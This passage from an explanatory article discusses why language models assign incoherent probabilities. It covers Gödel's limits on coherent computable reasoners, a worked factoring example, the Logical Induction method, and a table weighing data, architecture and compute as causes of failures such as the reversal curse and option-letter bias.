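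The theory is too loose to explain the inconsistencies. An approximation can fail in any direction, so the theory alone doesn't predict that a model will answer a question about A's composition but not the reverse, or that it will prefer option A to option D.

### Limits on every computable reasoner

Some incoherence is unavoidable for any reasoner that accepts the basic rules of arithmetic and runs on a computer. Suppose a program gives every statement of arithmetic a probability, these probabilities are coherent, and everything provable from the standard axioms has probability 1. A second program could then go through the statements one by one and keep each statement or its negation, always choosing one that has a positive probability together with those already kept. This second program would answer every question in arithmetic consistently. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a form strengthened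 by J. Barkley Rosser, rules out such a program, so the first program can't exist either.

Limited time creates the same problem on a smaller scale. 8,051 is the product of two primes. Before working them out, a forecaster might give a probability of 1/4 to each possible last digit of the smaller prime (1, 3, 7 and 9). These probabilities add up to 1, but they conflict with the forecaster's certainty about the rules of multiplication, which imply that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Someone who had done the calculation could sell the forecaster bets on the other three digits at a guaranteed profit.

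A reasoner can be coherent but useless if it treats every simple claim as false and derives the truth of compound claims such as "A or B" from those. The conflict arises when a reasoner tries to stay consistent with everything it knows but can't work out all the consequences.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method for such a reasoner. The method treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Each day, it sets new prices while a separate process gradually proves theorems. It chooses the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

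The prices converge to a coherent set of probabilities, but on any given day they can contradict one another. The method can still learn simple relationships between claims long before it learns the answers. If a fast program generates groups of claims, and exactly one claim in each group is true, such as the four possible last digits of a prime factor, the prices in later groups add up to nearly 1, even when nobody has yet calculated which claim is true.

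The method is far too slow to use, and its guarantees don't specify how long this learning takes. But it suggests which failures limited computation can explain. A model that answers without written reasoning does only a fixed amount of computation per token, so we shouldn't expect it to factor a large number or solve the integrals in ProteinWorld. Making the probabilities of "the shop will survive" and "the shop will close" add up to 1 requires almost no computation, so failures to do this need another explanation.

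### The causes compared

In the table, "for" and "against" describe the direction of the evidence for each explanation.

| Failure | Data | Architecture or objective | Limited training or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal curse | Against: an ideal predictor would learn the reverse | For: predicting randomly hidden words removed it in artificial tests | Against: GPT-3 failed at every size tested |
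| Forward-backward gap | Against: a perfect predictor has none | Unknown | Mixed: it grew with size, but limited computing time can cause it |
| Probability on noncanonical token splits | Against: they never occur in training data | For: excluding them lowers the loss | Unknown |
| Drift over later coin flips | Against: human habits don't explain a rising share of 1s | Against: transformers can match exact Bayesian predictors | For: fine-tuning on similar data reduced it |
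| Order of examples | Mixed: order can be evidence, but not after a random shuffle | For: restarting the position count cut the variance 21-fold | Mixed: newer models are less sensitive, but still affected |
| Preference for option letters | Against: models trained on the same data had different favorites | Unknown | For: it mostly shrank in larger models |
| Related claims that don't add up | For: people's answers deviate in similar ways | For: penalizing contradictions nearly removed them in a small model | For: deviations were smaller in larger models |
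| Updates that break Bayes' theorem | Mixed: writing habits may explain some of them | Unknown | For: larger models were more consistent |
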